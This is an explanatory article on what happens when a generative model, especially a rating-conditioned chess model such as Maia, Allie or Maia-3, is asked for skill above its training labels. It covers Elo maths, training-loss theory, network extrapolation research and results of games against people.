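# Asking a generative model for more skill or quality than its training data contain

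## What it means to ask for more than the data contain

Generative models are computer programs that learn from a large collection of examples, such as chess games, web pages or photographs, how to produce new examples of the same kind. Developers sometimes label each training example with a measure of skill or quality, such as the rating of the player who made the moves, the total reward a robot collected, or a tag for the quality of a text. The model takes this label as an input, so a user can later ask for output of a certain standard by setting the input to a chosen value. Users can often choose a value higher than any label in the training data. For example, someone could set the rating input to 3500 on a model that learned chess from the games of players rated up to 2600.

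*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a program that comes close to this case. It predicts human moves from a rating on a scale that runs up to 5000, so it can process a rating of 3500. Its training games include some above 2600, so its ceiling is less clear-cut than the one in the example. CSSLab's public release, *Maia-3*, lets users set the rating.

### What a rating of 3500 means

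An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For players A and B with ratings Ra and Rb,

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

This is the standard formula of the US federation's system (Glickman and Doan, 2025, *The US Chess Rating system*). If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.32, and A's expected score is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. The international federation uses a table that follows a slightly different curve. FIDE (2023) lists 0.76 and 0.92 for the same gaps.

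The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the scale has no top, and 3500 has a definite meaning even if nobody has reached it. A player rated 3500 should score about 0.994 against opponents rated 2600, which is equivalent to drawing one game in roughly ninety and winning the rest. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) puts the strongest human, Magnus Carlsen, at 2831 and the chess engine Stockfish at an estimated 3642. Asking for 3500 therefore means asking for play far above any person's and a little below a leading engine's. This comparison is rough because a rating describes results only within one pool of players, and Carlsen's comes from games against people while Stockfish's comes from games against other programs.

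### Conditional training

In conditional training, the model receives the label c of a training example x and then learns to predict x, so that it comes to approximate p(x|c), the probability of each possible example given the label. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, did this with 91 million online games. They placed two control tokens before each game, one for each player's rating, and trained the network to predict every move from the ratings and the moves so far. Conditioning happens later, when a user fixes the label at some value while the model generates.

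The same scheme works for text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website before each web document and computed the training error only on the document's words. The model therefore learned to predict a document's text given its website, but was not trained to predict the website.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, the average error of its predictions. With q(x|c) for the probability that the network assigns, the loss is

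L = − Σ p(c) Σ p(x|c) log q(x|c),

where the outer sum runs over labels and the inner one over examples. Each label counts in proportion to p(c), its share of the data. If games at 1500 make up five percent of the collection, errors at 1500 make up five percent of the average. Games at 3500 make up none of it, so errors there have a weight of exactly zero. Imagine two networks that behave identically at every rating up to 2600. At 3500 one of them plays like Stockfish and the other picks legal moves at random. Their losses are equal to the last decimal, and no amount of training on these games could separate them.

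Developers can give scarce labels more weight in the average. Zhang and colleagues, whose raw data were heavily skewed towards weak players, removed games from the most common ratings until each 100-point band held roughly the same number. Rebalancing does not help with a label that has no games.

Bayes' rule leads to the same place by another route:

p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c).

Inside the label range, the rule starts from the whole collection, p(x), then raises the share of games that tend to carry the label c and lowers the share of the rest. At 3500, p(c|x) is zero for every game in the collection and so is the divisor p(c), so the expression becomes 0/0 and has no value. Where labels vary continuously, any single exact value has probability zero, so the argument has to use densities instead, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. A rating of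 1847.3 that nobody happened to hold still has a positive density because many games have ratings close to it, but above 2600 the density is zero. It is also hard to say what the correct answer at 3500 would have been, because Maia Chess describes its program as trained to play like a human rather than to win, and no human plays at 3500.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, turned this into a theorem about agents, programs that choose actions step by step and that receive as their label a target return, the total reward they should obtain. The theorem bounds how far the reward of an agent trained on finite data can fall short of what the ideal agent for that target would earn. The bound is

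(C/α) H² √(2L),

where H is the number of steps, L the expected training loss, C a measure of how far the ideal agent strays into situations that are rare in the data, and α the smallest probability, over all situations, with which the requested return occurs in the data. As α shrinks the bound grows, and at α = 0 there is no bound at all. Losing a guarantee is different from failing, of course. Brandfonbrener and colleagues themselves point out that a sufficiently simple and structured model can use its low-scoring examples to learn something about high-scoring ones.

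So whatever the model does at 3500 comes from how its design, starting weights and course of training extend what it learned elsewhere. Image generators trained on the same data can do this quite differently. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image generators on simple shapes with exact numerical labels. In one test, the label was the angle of an arrow. The training data covered every degree from 45 to 315, and the researchers then asked for the missing angles. They trained ten models, changing only the random seed. All ten were perfect inside the range. Outside it, four stayed within two degrees of the requested angle on average, three missed by 8 to 15 degrees, and three missed by more than 30 near the angle farthest from the data. An angle doesn't measure quality, but asking for one outside the training range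 has the same form as asking a chess model to play at 3500.

When Sethi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images of the same kind, accuracy outside the range changed only within the noise.

A label that was not in the training data can still be useful. Gao and colleagues wrote a website name to suit each of ten tests, some of them invented, and put it before the questions. Their model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model given the same names went from 55.7 to 55.8. The gain is small and comes from a single training run. A plausible explanation is that an invented name is made of familiar words, which a network can interpret from other names. A rating of 3500 gives a network less information, because its only connection to the known ratings is its position on the same scale.

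### Exceeding the label range and exceeding the best example

Discussions of such requests often confuse two questions. The first is whether the model responds sensibly to a label above the range of labels in its training data. The second is whether it produces anything better than the best example in that data, which here is the play of the strongest person. A model can do either without doing the other.

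A model can outperform everyone it learned from even if its label is within the training range, or it has no label. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained on human games played at a higher level than those games because the researchers used low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely moves more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. Individual players blunder in different places, so the most likely move is often better than the move any one of them would have made. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) treats this as one of three ways an imitator can outdo its sources. The other two, which also need no unseen label, are relying on each expert within that expert's specialism and combining what several experts know.

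The converse is just as easy to picture. Someone enters 3500, the model accepts the number, and it plays at 2500.

A model's strength at the 3500 setting is, on its own, weak evidence that the higher label improved its play. Suppose it plays at 2750 there, which is better than any player in the data but far short of the request. The useful comparison is with the same model at the 2600 setting, under the same sampling. If it plays at 2750 there too, the extra 900 points on the label did nothing, and the model is stronger than the players in its data for some other reason.

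### What the label measures

What it means to go above the highest label also depends on what the label measures, and labels for quality come in three kinds.

A chess rating is a label for a player's average skill over many games. Glickman and Doan count a rating as established only once it is based on more than 25 games, and under their formula a player with a long record who scores half a point more than expected in a four-game event gains about seven rating points. A 2600 player's brilliant games and the games spoiled by a slip therefore carry roughly the same label, and a model conditioned on 2600 learns the mixture of both.

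An outcome label, the score of a single attempt, reflects luck as well as skill. In a minimal example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent has two actions. One always pays 0.9, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The data contain both actions equally often. If the agent is asked for a return of 1, the highest label in the data, Bayes' rule assigns the gamble a probability of 1, because only the gamble has ever produced that return. The agent then earns 0.1 on average instead of 0.9, even though the requested return appears in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, with outcome labels, a high request favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average. The survey treats a return far above any in the data as a further problem, an "extrapolation request" that the training objective does not constrain.

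Labels of judged quality come from a reader or, more often now, from a classifier, a program that grades examples. Gao and colleagues used a classifier to select the best 70 percent of a pool of web documents for a comparison run, and such grades can also serve as training labels. The grades are only as reliable as the judge, since any habit that impresses the judge raises them. The scale also usually has a top label, such as "high quality", so anyone who wants more must ask some other way, for instance by raising the guidance scale, a factor that multiplies the difference the label makes to the output.

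### What can happen above the range

One possibility is that the trend continues, which is extrapolation in the strict sense. *Generating Physically Plausible Parachute Dynamics with Deep Generative Modeling* (2026) describes a model that learned how a parachute swings from trajectories at wind speeds of 15 and 25 knots and was then asked for speeds from 10 to 30. Beyond both ends of the training range, the canopy's average pitch kept shifting in the direction it had taken between the two training speeds. A real canopy might shift by a different amount, because a trend can continue at the wrong rate. *RAR* (2026), a paper on models that generate video of a game as someone plays it, tested frame rates above the trained range using a ratio in which 1 means that motion scales as it does in real footage. Two environments overshot, at 1.19 and 1.27, and a third undershot, at 0.86. A chess model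 that climbed only to 3000 when set to 3500 would also be continuing the trend at the wrong rate.

The output may instead saturate, meaning that it stops improving at or below the level of the best training examples, however high the label goes. Ratings of 2700, 3500 and 5000 would then all produce the play of a 2600 player. In the arrow experiment, one network design scored 11.2 percent on the unseen angles, which is the score a program would get by always drawing the nearest angle in the training data.

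Quality can also fall. Sethi and colleagues trained a model to draw a single circle at a given position, and its accuracy dropped from 49 percent at 4.6 pixels outside the trained area to 11 percent at 5.8 pixels. Some of the failed images contained several circles. The chess counterpart would be a model that plays worse when asked for a rating of 3500 than when asked for 2600.

The remaining possibility is that the model exaggerates only the surface signs of quality, features that accompany good work in the data but don't make it good. Strong players tend to know more opening theory, so a model set to 3500 might recite longer openings and then play the middle of the game no better than before. Training does little to prevent this, because opening knowledge and playing strength rise together across the labels it covers. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*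 (2026) reports that a model given a label from outside its data still produces coherent, plausible results that vary little between samples, much as it does for familiar labels. In chess, a few hundred games against rated opponents would expose the weakness. But essays and pictures are usually checked by another judge, and if that judge also favours length or saturated colour, the grade will rise even though the work is no better.

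## How a network responds to a label outside the range it was trained on

A neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers, called vectors, so a rating has to become a vector before it can affect the output. Designers can encode ratings in several ways, and their choice determines what a request for a higher rating can mean. Some encodings have no separate input for a rating of 3500, while others accept it as a valid input even though it is higher than any in the training games.

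### Four encodings for a rating

The simplest encoding gives each value its own token with its own learned vector. Each vector starts out random, and training adjusts it only through examples that contain its token. If no training game contains the token for 3500, its vector is still arbitrary after training and doesn't reflect that 3500 comes after 2600. Zhang and colleagues considered this encoding for Allie, their chess program, and rejected it for reasons that apply even inside the training range. Few games have any one exact rating, and separate tokens don't express that two players five points apart are closer than two players 500 points apart.

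In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) sort ratings into bands and learn one vector per band. Players rated up to 1000 share a vector, each 100 points from there to 2000 has its own, and everyone above 2000 shares the last. They argue that playing style doesn't change in proportion to rating, and that players of similar strength make similar mistakes, so the model can learn from them together. Ratings of 2001, 2600 and 3500 all select the same vector, so they produce the same prediction for the same position and opponent. This encoding forces saturation, probably well below the level of the best players in the data, because one vector has to represent everyone above 2000.

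A general language model can receive the number as text. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a game record whose header gave White's rating as 2900 and Black's as 2800, and someone could just as easily type 3500. The model already has trained vectors for the digits, so only their combination in that place might be new. Even the combination might not be new, since chess programs have ratings that high and the model's training text may include their games.

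However, a network may still mishandle a new combination of familiar parts. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on addition and subtraction while leaving out four problems that combined 5 and 7. In a run with identical regularisation settings for every model, a network with about 1,460 weights answered the missing problems correctly in all 40 attempts. Networks with about 5,300, 19,900 and 10.6 million weights got 98 percent of the other problems right but failed all 40 attempts at the missing ones. Four small sums are weak evidence about chess ratings.

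Allie uses a fourth encoding. It learns two vectors, one for weak players and one for strong players, and blends them according to the rating k:

e(k) = (1 − w) e_weak + w e_strong, where w = (k − 500)/2500.

A rating of 500 gives the pure weak vector, and 3000 gives the pure strong one. At 3500, the program adds 1.2 times the strong vector and subtracts 0.2 times the weak one. Monroe and colleagues used the same scheme for Maia-3 but put the weak vector at 0 and the strong one at 5000, so the weight on the strong vector at rating k is w = k/5000.

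| Rating | Allie: weak | Allie: strong | Maia-3: weak | Maia-3: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1500 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2600 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 3000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3500 | −0.20 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5000 | −0.80 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the Maia-3 columns, 3500 and 5000 are both outside the training data, although 3500 looks like an ordinary blend and 5000 is a pure vector. Monroe and colleagues describe the vector at 5000 as engine-level, but the training games were played by people on Lichess, none of them rated anywhere near 5000. That strong vector gets its values only from its part in the blends for ratings that people hold. A weight of 0.70 is as far outside the data for Maia-3 as 1.20 is for Allie.

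It is hard to say exactly where the training data end. Monroe and colleagues drew equally from 22 rating bands, and the highest, for players above 2600, has no upper limit, but games far above 2600 are rare. In the standard test set they took from Zhang and colleagues, only 205 of 884,049 positions carry a rating above 2850. Predictions can also get worse before the data run out. *Chessformer v0* (Albert-Roulhac, 2024) describes a small, unrelated model tested on ratings from 1000 to 2900. Its accuracy was best between 1100 and 2200, where games were plentiful.

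Allie, Maia-2 and Maia-3 also take the opponent's rating, so a request for 3500 needs a second number. If both ratings are set to 3500, the input describes a game that no two people have played. An opponent rating of 2600 makes the game a mismatch, and mismatches are scarce enough even within the human range that Tang and colleagues had to oversample them.

The blended encoding is simpler than it looks. Rearranging the formula gives

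e(k) = e_weak + w (e_strong − e_weak),

which is a fixed starting point plus a step along one fixed direction, with the length of the step set by the rating. Monroe and colleagues accordingly note that feeding in the rating as a plain number would give the model the same capacity. So it helps to know what a network does when a number at its input rises past all the values it was trained on, and researchers have studied this in much plainer networks than a chess model.

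### Continuing in a straight line

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, examined feedforward networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple function to the result. They used the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. As an input moves outward along a line, each unit of a two-layer network switches on or off at most once. The output changes at a constant rate between one switch and the next, and after the last switch it continues at a constant rate however far the input moves.

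That alone doesn't say how soon the last switch comes. Xu and colleagues proved that it effectively comes early, for very wide two-layer networks trained on squared error. Take a point x₀ at distance t from the origin in the direction v, and move a further distance h the same way. Then

f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) ≈ β h,

where β is a constant slope for that direction, and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

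The researchers tested this by training ordinary networks of two and four layers on curved functions such as squares, square roots and cosine waves. Each network had 20,000 training examples, typically with every input between −1 and 1 or in an even narrower range. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they followed 5,000 random directions out of the training region, collected 100 predictions along each, and fitted a straight line to them. The fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight, in more than 96 percent of cases. For most of the functions, a straight line was the wrong answer, since a square, for example, keeps curving.

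If this pattern holds for a skill label, whatever was changing with the rating at the top of the data keeps changing at the same rate above that range. A chess model computes a score for every move and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the scores change linearly with the rating, each extra 100 points multiplies the odds between two moves by the same factor.

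In an invented example, players rated 2200 choose move A 80 percent of the time and move B 20 percent, while players rated 2600 choose A 67 percent of the time and B 33 percent. The odds on B have doubled in 400 points, from 1:4 to 1:2. If they keep doubling at that rate, the two moves are equally likely at 3000, and B gets about 70 percent at 3500. This happens whether B is a deep idea that weaker players miss or an opening line in fashion among masters. At a high enough rating, nearly all the probability goes to the move whose score climbs fastest with rating, which may not be the best move.

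Even within the training range, the probability a model assigns to the correct move does not always rise steadily with skill. Tang and colleagues found that it rose steadily in 1 percent of positions for the original Maia, which used a separate network for each rating level, and in 27 percent for Maia-2. In the remaining positions, the probability failed to rise at some step, so extrapolating from the top of the range could lead away from the correct move.

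A network can extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is a straight line, but Xu and colleagues found that its training data must spread out in every direction. When they held one input fixed, or allowed it only one sign, the error outside the training region was much larger. They connect this with misleading correlations, which leave some combinations of features out of the data, as when a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts. Chess data have similar gaps because ratings and positions don't vary independently. For example, a master is rarely a queen down after five moves.

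Changing the form of the input can also make a relationship closer to linear. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how bodies move under gravity, and the networks did badly with masses and distances outside the training range. They extrapolated better when the researchers computed part of the law of gravitation, mass times displacement over distance cubed, and supplied it as an input. This added no new information, but it made the rest of the calculation nearly linear.

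The units of a skill label affect how far a request falls outside the training range. Suppose a designer replaced each rating with the expected score against a 2000-rated opponent. A 2600 player would get the label 0.969 and a 3500 player 0.9998. A request for 3500 would then be only slightly outside that range, and the network would probably treat it much like 2600.

### Drifting towards a constant

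Other experiments found something close to the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. They then tested each network on inputs increasingly unlike its training data, such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, or reviews from different users. To measure the difference, they trained a small classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. It scored 0.5 when it couldn't separate them and 1 when it separated them perfectly.

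As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a network that sorts images into classes, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data. For one that estimates age from a face, it is the average age, with a wide margin of uncertainty. This happened in image networks and in a transformer that read text, and under three different training losses.

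Kang and colleagues traced a network's response to unfamiliar inputs to the way signals weaken inside it. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, roughly those along which the training examples varied. An unfamiliar input lies largely outside these directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal than it would for a familiar one. Each layer also adds a constant, its bias, regardless of the input. When the signal is faint, the biases determine the output. In the networks the researchers examined, the biases alone produced nearly the best single prediction for all the training examples.

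A skill label is only a small part of a chess model's input, and the board is still familiar when the label is 3500. The full effect, in which the model would suggest the same moves in every position, is therefore unlikely. A partial effect seems more plausible, in which the model mostly ignores the label but still responds to the board. It would then predict the average choice of all the players in its data who reached that position. Zhang and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues balanced their data across ratings, so that average includes beginners as well as masters. A request for 3500 would produce roughly mid-range play, worse than the same model gives at 2600. This extends the finding of Kang and colleagues by analogy, as they did not study labels of this sort.

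*Exactness at Inference* (2026) regards this failure as the more dangerous one because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than a number that is off the scale. A chess player would quickly notice mid-range play, but a reader might not notice that a text meant to be exceptional was only average.

The drift has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that the age estimates moved towards the constant when they blurred the faces, but away from it when they added random bright and dark pixels. The more noise they added, the older the network estimated the faces to be. They are not sure why, but they suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise exaggerated a feature associated with high ages in the training data, and the estimate rose as a result.

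### Which pattern a skill label should follow

*Exactness at Inference* says both findings hold, but under different conditions. Networks tend to extend the last straight piece unless something in their design limits the output. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, normalisation layers limit the size of the signals, and when inputs have very many dimensions, the output for a distant example depends on little more than the biases. Chess transformers have all of these features, so by this account their output should drift towards a constant.

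The mechanism in Kang and colleagues' networks gives a reason for doubt. The signal fades when an input leaves the directions that the weights respond to. In Allie or Maia-3, the vector for 3500 lies on the same line as the vectors for 1000 and 2600, only further along, and the weights have learned to respond to movement along that line. An untrained token has a random vector instead, which in a space of several hundred dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction the network has learned to use. The label's effect is therefore more likely to fade with one token per value, and more likely to keep pushing the output in the same direction with blended vectors. This is an inference from the mechanism, since neither group ran the comparison.

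Normalisation should weaken the push without removing it. A normalisation layer rescales the vector it receives to a standard size, so mainly the vector's direction matters. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide feedforward network within bounds, however far the input lies from the training data. This revises the account by Xu and colleagues, in which the output continues along a straight line indefinitely. The proof doesn't cover transformers, but a small calculation shows how normalisation would weaken the push in Allie, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-2, a design with normalisation in every layer.

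Suppose, for illustration, that Allie's weak and strong vectors have equal length and are at right angles. Between 500 and 3000, the blended vector turns through 90 degrees. Raising the rating to 3500 turns it another 9.5 degrees, and at 5000 it is 24 degrees past the strong vector. No rating can turn it more than 45 degrees past. Each additional 500 points changes the input less than the previous 500, so the effect of the label levels off. Where it levels off depends on the learned vectors and how the later layers process them, and the output can be bad even if it is bounded.

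Levelling off can also happen right at the edge of the data. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, use the example of a cannon whose log contains only shots with launch velocities from 30 to 60. When a standard network trained on the log is asked for the path of a shot at 65, the path it predicts falls short of the target, because its predictions stop changing near 60. This is compatible with the straight-line result if the line is flat there. A chess model could easily have a flat stretch at the top, where there are few games and the differences between a 2600 player and a 2700 player are subtle.

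Ousherovitch and Wang's remedy is to train the network on the differences between tasks. It learns from pairs of known shots how a path changes when the velocity rises by 5, then applies that change to the known path at 60, so only the combination is new. The equivalent for chess would be to learn what separates a 1700 player from a 2600 player and apply the same change to the 2600 player to reach 3500. Ousherovitch and Wang say their method works only where the tasks share such a structure. Cannon shots do, because 5 extra units of velocity act by the same laws of motion at 60 as at 40. Human games contain no evidence on whether repeating the improvement from 1700 to 2600 would produce a 3500 player.

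## Chess models that are told the player's rating

Chess programs that take a rating as an input learned to predict the move a person of that rating would make, including mistakes, rather than to win. When someone asks for a high rating, the program therefore predicts what a strong player would do, which may not be the best move.

### From nine networks to one

This line of models began with Maia. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) describes nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in its band. The networks use the design of AlphaZero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, but they were trained to predict the moves in human games.

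Maia matched human moves more than half the time, while weakened versions of Stockfish matched them 35 to 40 percent of the time. Even when a player made a serious blunder, Maia predicted that exact move about a quarter of the time. Each of the nine networks was most accurate for players near its own rating, so 1100-rated players evidently make characteristic mistakes that a program can learn. In one position, the networks for 1100 to 1400 predicted a tempting pawn move that wastes most of White's advantage, while the networks for 1500 and above predicted the correct capture. Each network represents a single rating band, so a user who wants stronger play than the 1900 network offers has no setting to raise.

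Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with a single one, Maia-2, trained on 169 million games. They tested how much its two rating inputs affect the move it predicts. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the prediction in at most 22 percent of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 percent.

Allie, a program by Zhang and colleagues, predicts a person's next move, how long they would think, when they would resign and who will win. The move it rated most likely matched the human one in 55.7 percent of test positions. Maia-3 matched 57.1 percent with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games from January 2023 to July 2025, in rating bands from below 600 to above 2600. Its lead over Allie was widest for very strong players, at up to 5 percentage points. Its accuracy fell above 2600, and Monroe and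 colleagues leave open whether such players are inherently harder to predict or the model has more to learn about them.

Monroe and colleagues measured how well Maia-3 predicts a player's moves, but not whether it plays at that player's strength. Zhang and colleagues measured both for Allie.

### Allie against people

Zhang and colleagues put four versions of Allie, along with Maia, on Lichess and collected 7,483 blitz games (usually three to five minutes per player for the whole game) against 2,412 people over several weeks. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and turned each program's score against a band into a performance rating, which is the rating a player would need to expect that score.

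The plain version set its rating input to the opponent's rating and sampled each move from its predicted probabilities. To find the upper limit of the network's strength without search, Zhang and colleagues included a version that kept the rating at 2500 and always played its most likely move. Two other versions looked ahead before moving. Maia used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating.

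| Program | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Score that implies against 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 1251 | 2138 | 11% |
| Allie, moves drawn at random from its predictions | 1134 | 2136 | 11% |
| Allie, rating fixed at 2500, likeliest move | 1799 | 2260 | 20% |
| Allie, equal search on every move | 1180 | 2318 | 26% |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 54% |

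The last column applies the Elo formula. For plain Allie, the rating gap is 2500 − 2136 = 364 points, which gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(364/400)) ≈ 0.11. This fits the actual score of 11.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues report against all players above 2400. With its input set to 2500, Allie scored about one point in nine against people who really had that rating.

The requested rating of 2500 was well within the range of Allie's training labels. About one Lichess player in 250 is rated at least 2500 (the 99.6th percentile), and Lichess ratings tend to run higher than those of chess federations. Allie fell 364 points short of a label it had seen many times, so there is little reason to expect it to reach 3500.

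Plain Allie was roughly evenly matched with its opponents up to about 2100, then did worse as they got stronger. If it performs near 2100 with the input at 2100, and at 2136 with the input at 2500, then the last 400 points of input added almost nothing to its playing strength. The effect of the input seems to have saturated hundreds of points below the highest ratings in its training data.

Maia's result suggests the same thing. The Maia network that played 2500-rated players had learned only from players rated 1900 to 1999, yet it performed at 2138, level with Allie. The comparison isn't quite fair if Maia always played its most likely move, since doing so seems to add more than 100 points to Allie's rating. Still, Allie had the games of much stronger players and a label that identified them, and neither gave it any advantage here.

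These figures come from a limited number of games. If the games were split evenly across five programs and eight rating bands, each figure would be based on fewer than 200 games, and the 2136 figure would have a margin of error of about 80 points either way. The 364-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 124-point gain from always playing the most likely move is less certain.

### Why Allie falls short of 2500

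Allie learned to reproduce mistakes, which can explain why it is no stronger than 2500 but not why it is so much weaker. Players rated 2500 make mistakes too, so a perfect copy of them, errors included, would score 50 percent against them.

Imitating errors badly could explain it. Allie spreads its probability over several moves, including some that no 2500-rated player would consider, and because it draws its moves at random, it occasionally plays one of these. If such losing moves had a combined probability of 1 percent in every position, for example, the chance of playing at least one in 40 moves would be 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. Against a strong opponent, one is usually enough to lose. An opponent rated 2038 wrote that a dropped piece "seemed to come out of nowhere", and many others mentioned blunders late in the game.

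Always playing the likeliest move, the extreme form of low-temperature sampling, should remove most of these stray moves, and it raised performance to 2260. This version scored 98 or 99 percent against 1100-rated players, but a 2500-rated player should lose only about one point in three thousand to them. Some blunders must therefore still be the network's first choice.

Strong games are also scarce, and balancing the rating bands could not add any. Zhang and colleagues trained other versions of Allie to see what limited it. Halving the training data lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, while doubling the size of the network raised it by only 0.3, so they concluded that the number of games was the limit. But these figures are averages over all ratings. Monroe and colleagues found that enlarging Maia-3 helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. They suggest that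 weak play is simple but erratic, so no network can predict much more than half of the moves, whereas strong play is consistent but takes a sophisticated model to predict. If so, a larger network should learn more from the same few strong games.

Strong games are scarce, and training on them alone can make a chess model weaker. In *Tracking vs. Deciding*, Li and Jiang (2026) trained a network that receives only the list of moves so far and has to work out where the pieces stand. They used only games from players rated 2200 or higher in blitz and 2500 or higher in bullet, where each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 53.8 percent in the opening, but fell from 43.5 to 39.9 percent in the middle of the game and from 46.8 to 40.4 percent in the endgame. The share of illegal moves rose from 1.06 to 1.82 percent, and the network lost a 100-game match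 to one trained on games from players of every level. Li and Jiang attribute this to the strange positions that weak players reach, since practice on them teaches the network to keep track of the board.

Keeping every game and giving those of strong players up to 20 times more weight in training produced better results. This raised the share of the training signal that came from high-rated games from about 5 to about 45 percent. The resulting network beat a similar one trained without the weighting by 41 wins to 24, with 35 draws. On Lichess it reached a bullet rating of 2570 over 253 games without using search. Bullet and blitz ratings come from separate pools, and bullet leaves human opponents little time to calculate, which helps a program that doesn't search. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a network trained on human games must level off near 2100.

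However, the rating label had a weak effect on this network too. Li and Jiang played it against itself, with one side set to 2600 and the other to 1200. A real 2600 player would score almost perfectly against a 1200 player. The 2600 side won 27 games and lost 13, which corresponds to a difference of at most about 130 points, since any draws would make it smaller. If the trend continued above the range, going from 2600 to 3500 would add about 80 more. Forty games give only a rough estimate, but the difference in strength was clearly a small fraction of the 1,400-point difference in labels.

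Li and Jiang then weighted strong games 200 times more than weak ones, which left the weakest players' games with about 0.5 percent of the training signal. The label stopped working, and the 2600 side won 17 games and lost 16. This makes sense if a network learns what a rating means from the contrast between weak and strong play, since the weak games now had little influence on training.

A person who plays a good move has often calculated what happens next, while Allie produces its move in a single pass through the network. The two search versions add some calculation. The program starts from the moves the network rates most likely, follows a line of play a little further, uses the network to estimate who is winning at the end of it, and passes that estimate back to the moves that led there. It explores promising lines more, and after a set number of rounds it picks a move based on the results.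 Allie examined 50 lines per move on average, compared with the tens of thousands of positions or more that AlphaZero assesses.

When Allie searched 50 lines on every move, its performance against 2500-rated players rose from 2136 to 2318. The adaptive version searched the same number of lines on average, but more in positions where the network predicted that a person would think for longer, and it reached 2528. Zhang and colleagues added no training games. What Allie had already learned from human games about likely moves and likely winners was enough to play at a 2500 level when combined with search.

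Networks that learned from engines show that a single pass can play chess at a high level. Li and Jiang cite a network of 270 million parameters that learned Stockfish's evaluations and reached a rating of 2895 in Lichess blitz without looking ahead, although it evaluates every legal move separately. Monroe and colleagues trained another network on the games of a strong engine. It chooses each move from a single pass and finished about 75 points above the first network in their tournament.

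The difference probably comes from what the networks were trained on. An engine's evaluation sums up a deep search, so a network that learns to predict it acquires some of the results of searching. A move in a blitz game comes from a few seconds of human calculation, and the network is trained only on the move. It can learn which moves strong players tend to find, but where the right move depends on one precise line, it may spread its probability over several plausible candidates. On this account, poor imitation of errors and missing calculation are largely the same problem. Entering a higher rating can't fix it, because that changes the network's input but still leaves it a single pass to compute a move.

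### What the rating changes inside the network

Two studies examined the internals of the Maia models to see what changes when the models are given a higher rating. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playing Dumb* whether Maia-2 has less chess knowledge available at low ratings or has the same knowledge and uses it differently. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and keeps playing it at every rating above that.

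Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the position from the numbers inside the network. Probes trained on 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, had an average accuracy of about 96 percent. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the eleven rating settings was only 0.57 percentage points. A probe trained at one setting also worked at the others. So even when the network is given a beginner's rating and predicts a move that loses its queen, the numbers inside it still encode that the queen is under attack.

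To test whether that information could produce good moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's output layer, which turns the internal numbers into a score for each move and contains 8.2 percent of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts, they trained a separate copy of the layer to give the best move. On new positions of the same kind, accuracy at rating settings below 1200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. It still reached 80.0 percent when they trained the layer only on the network's internal states at the highest rating and then used it at the low ones.

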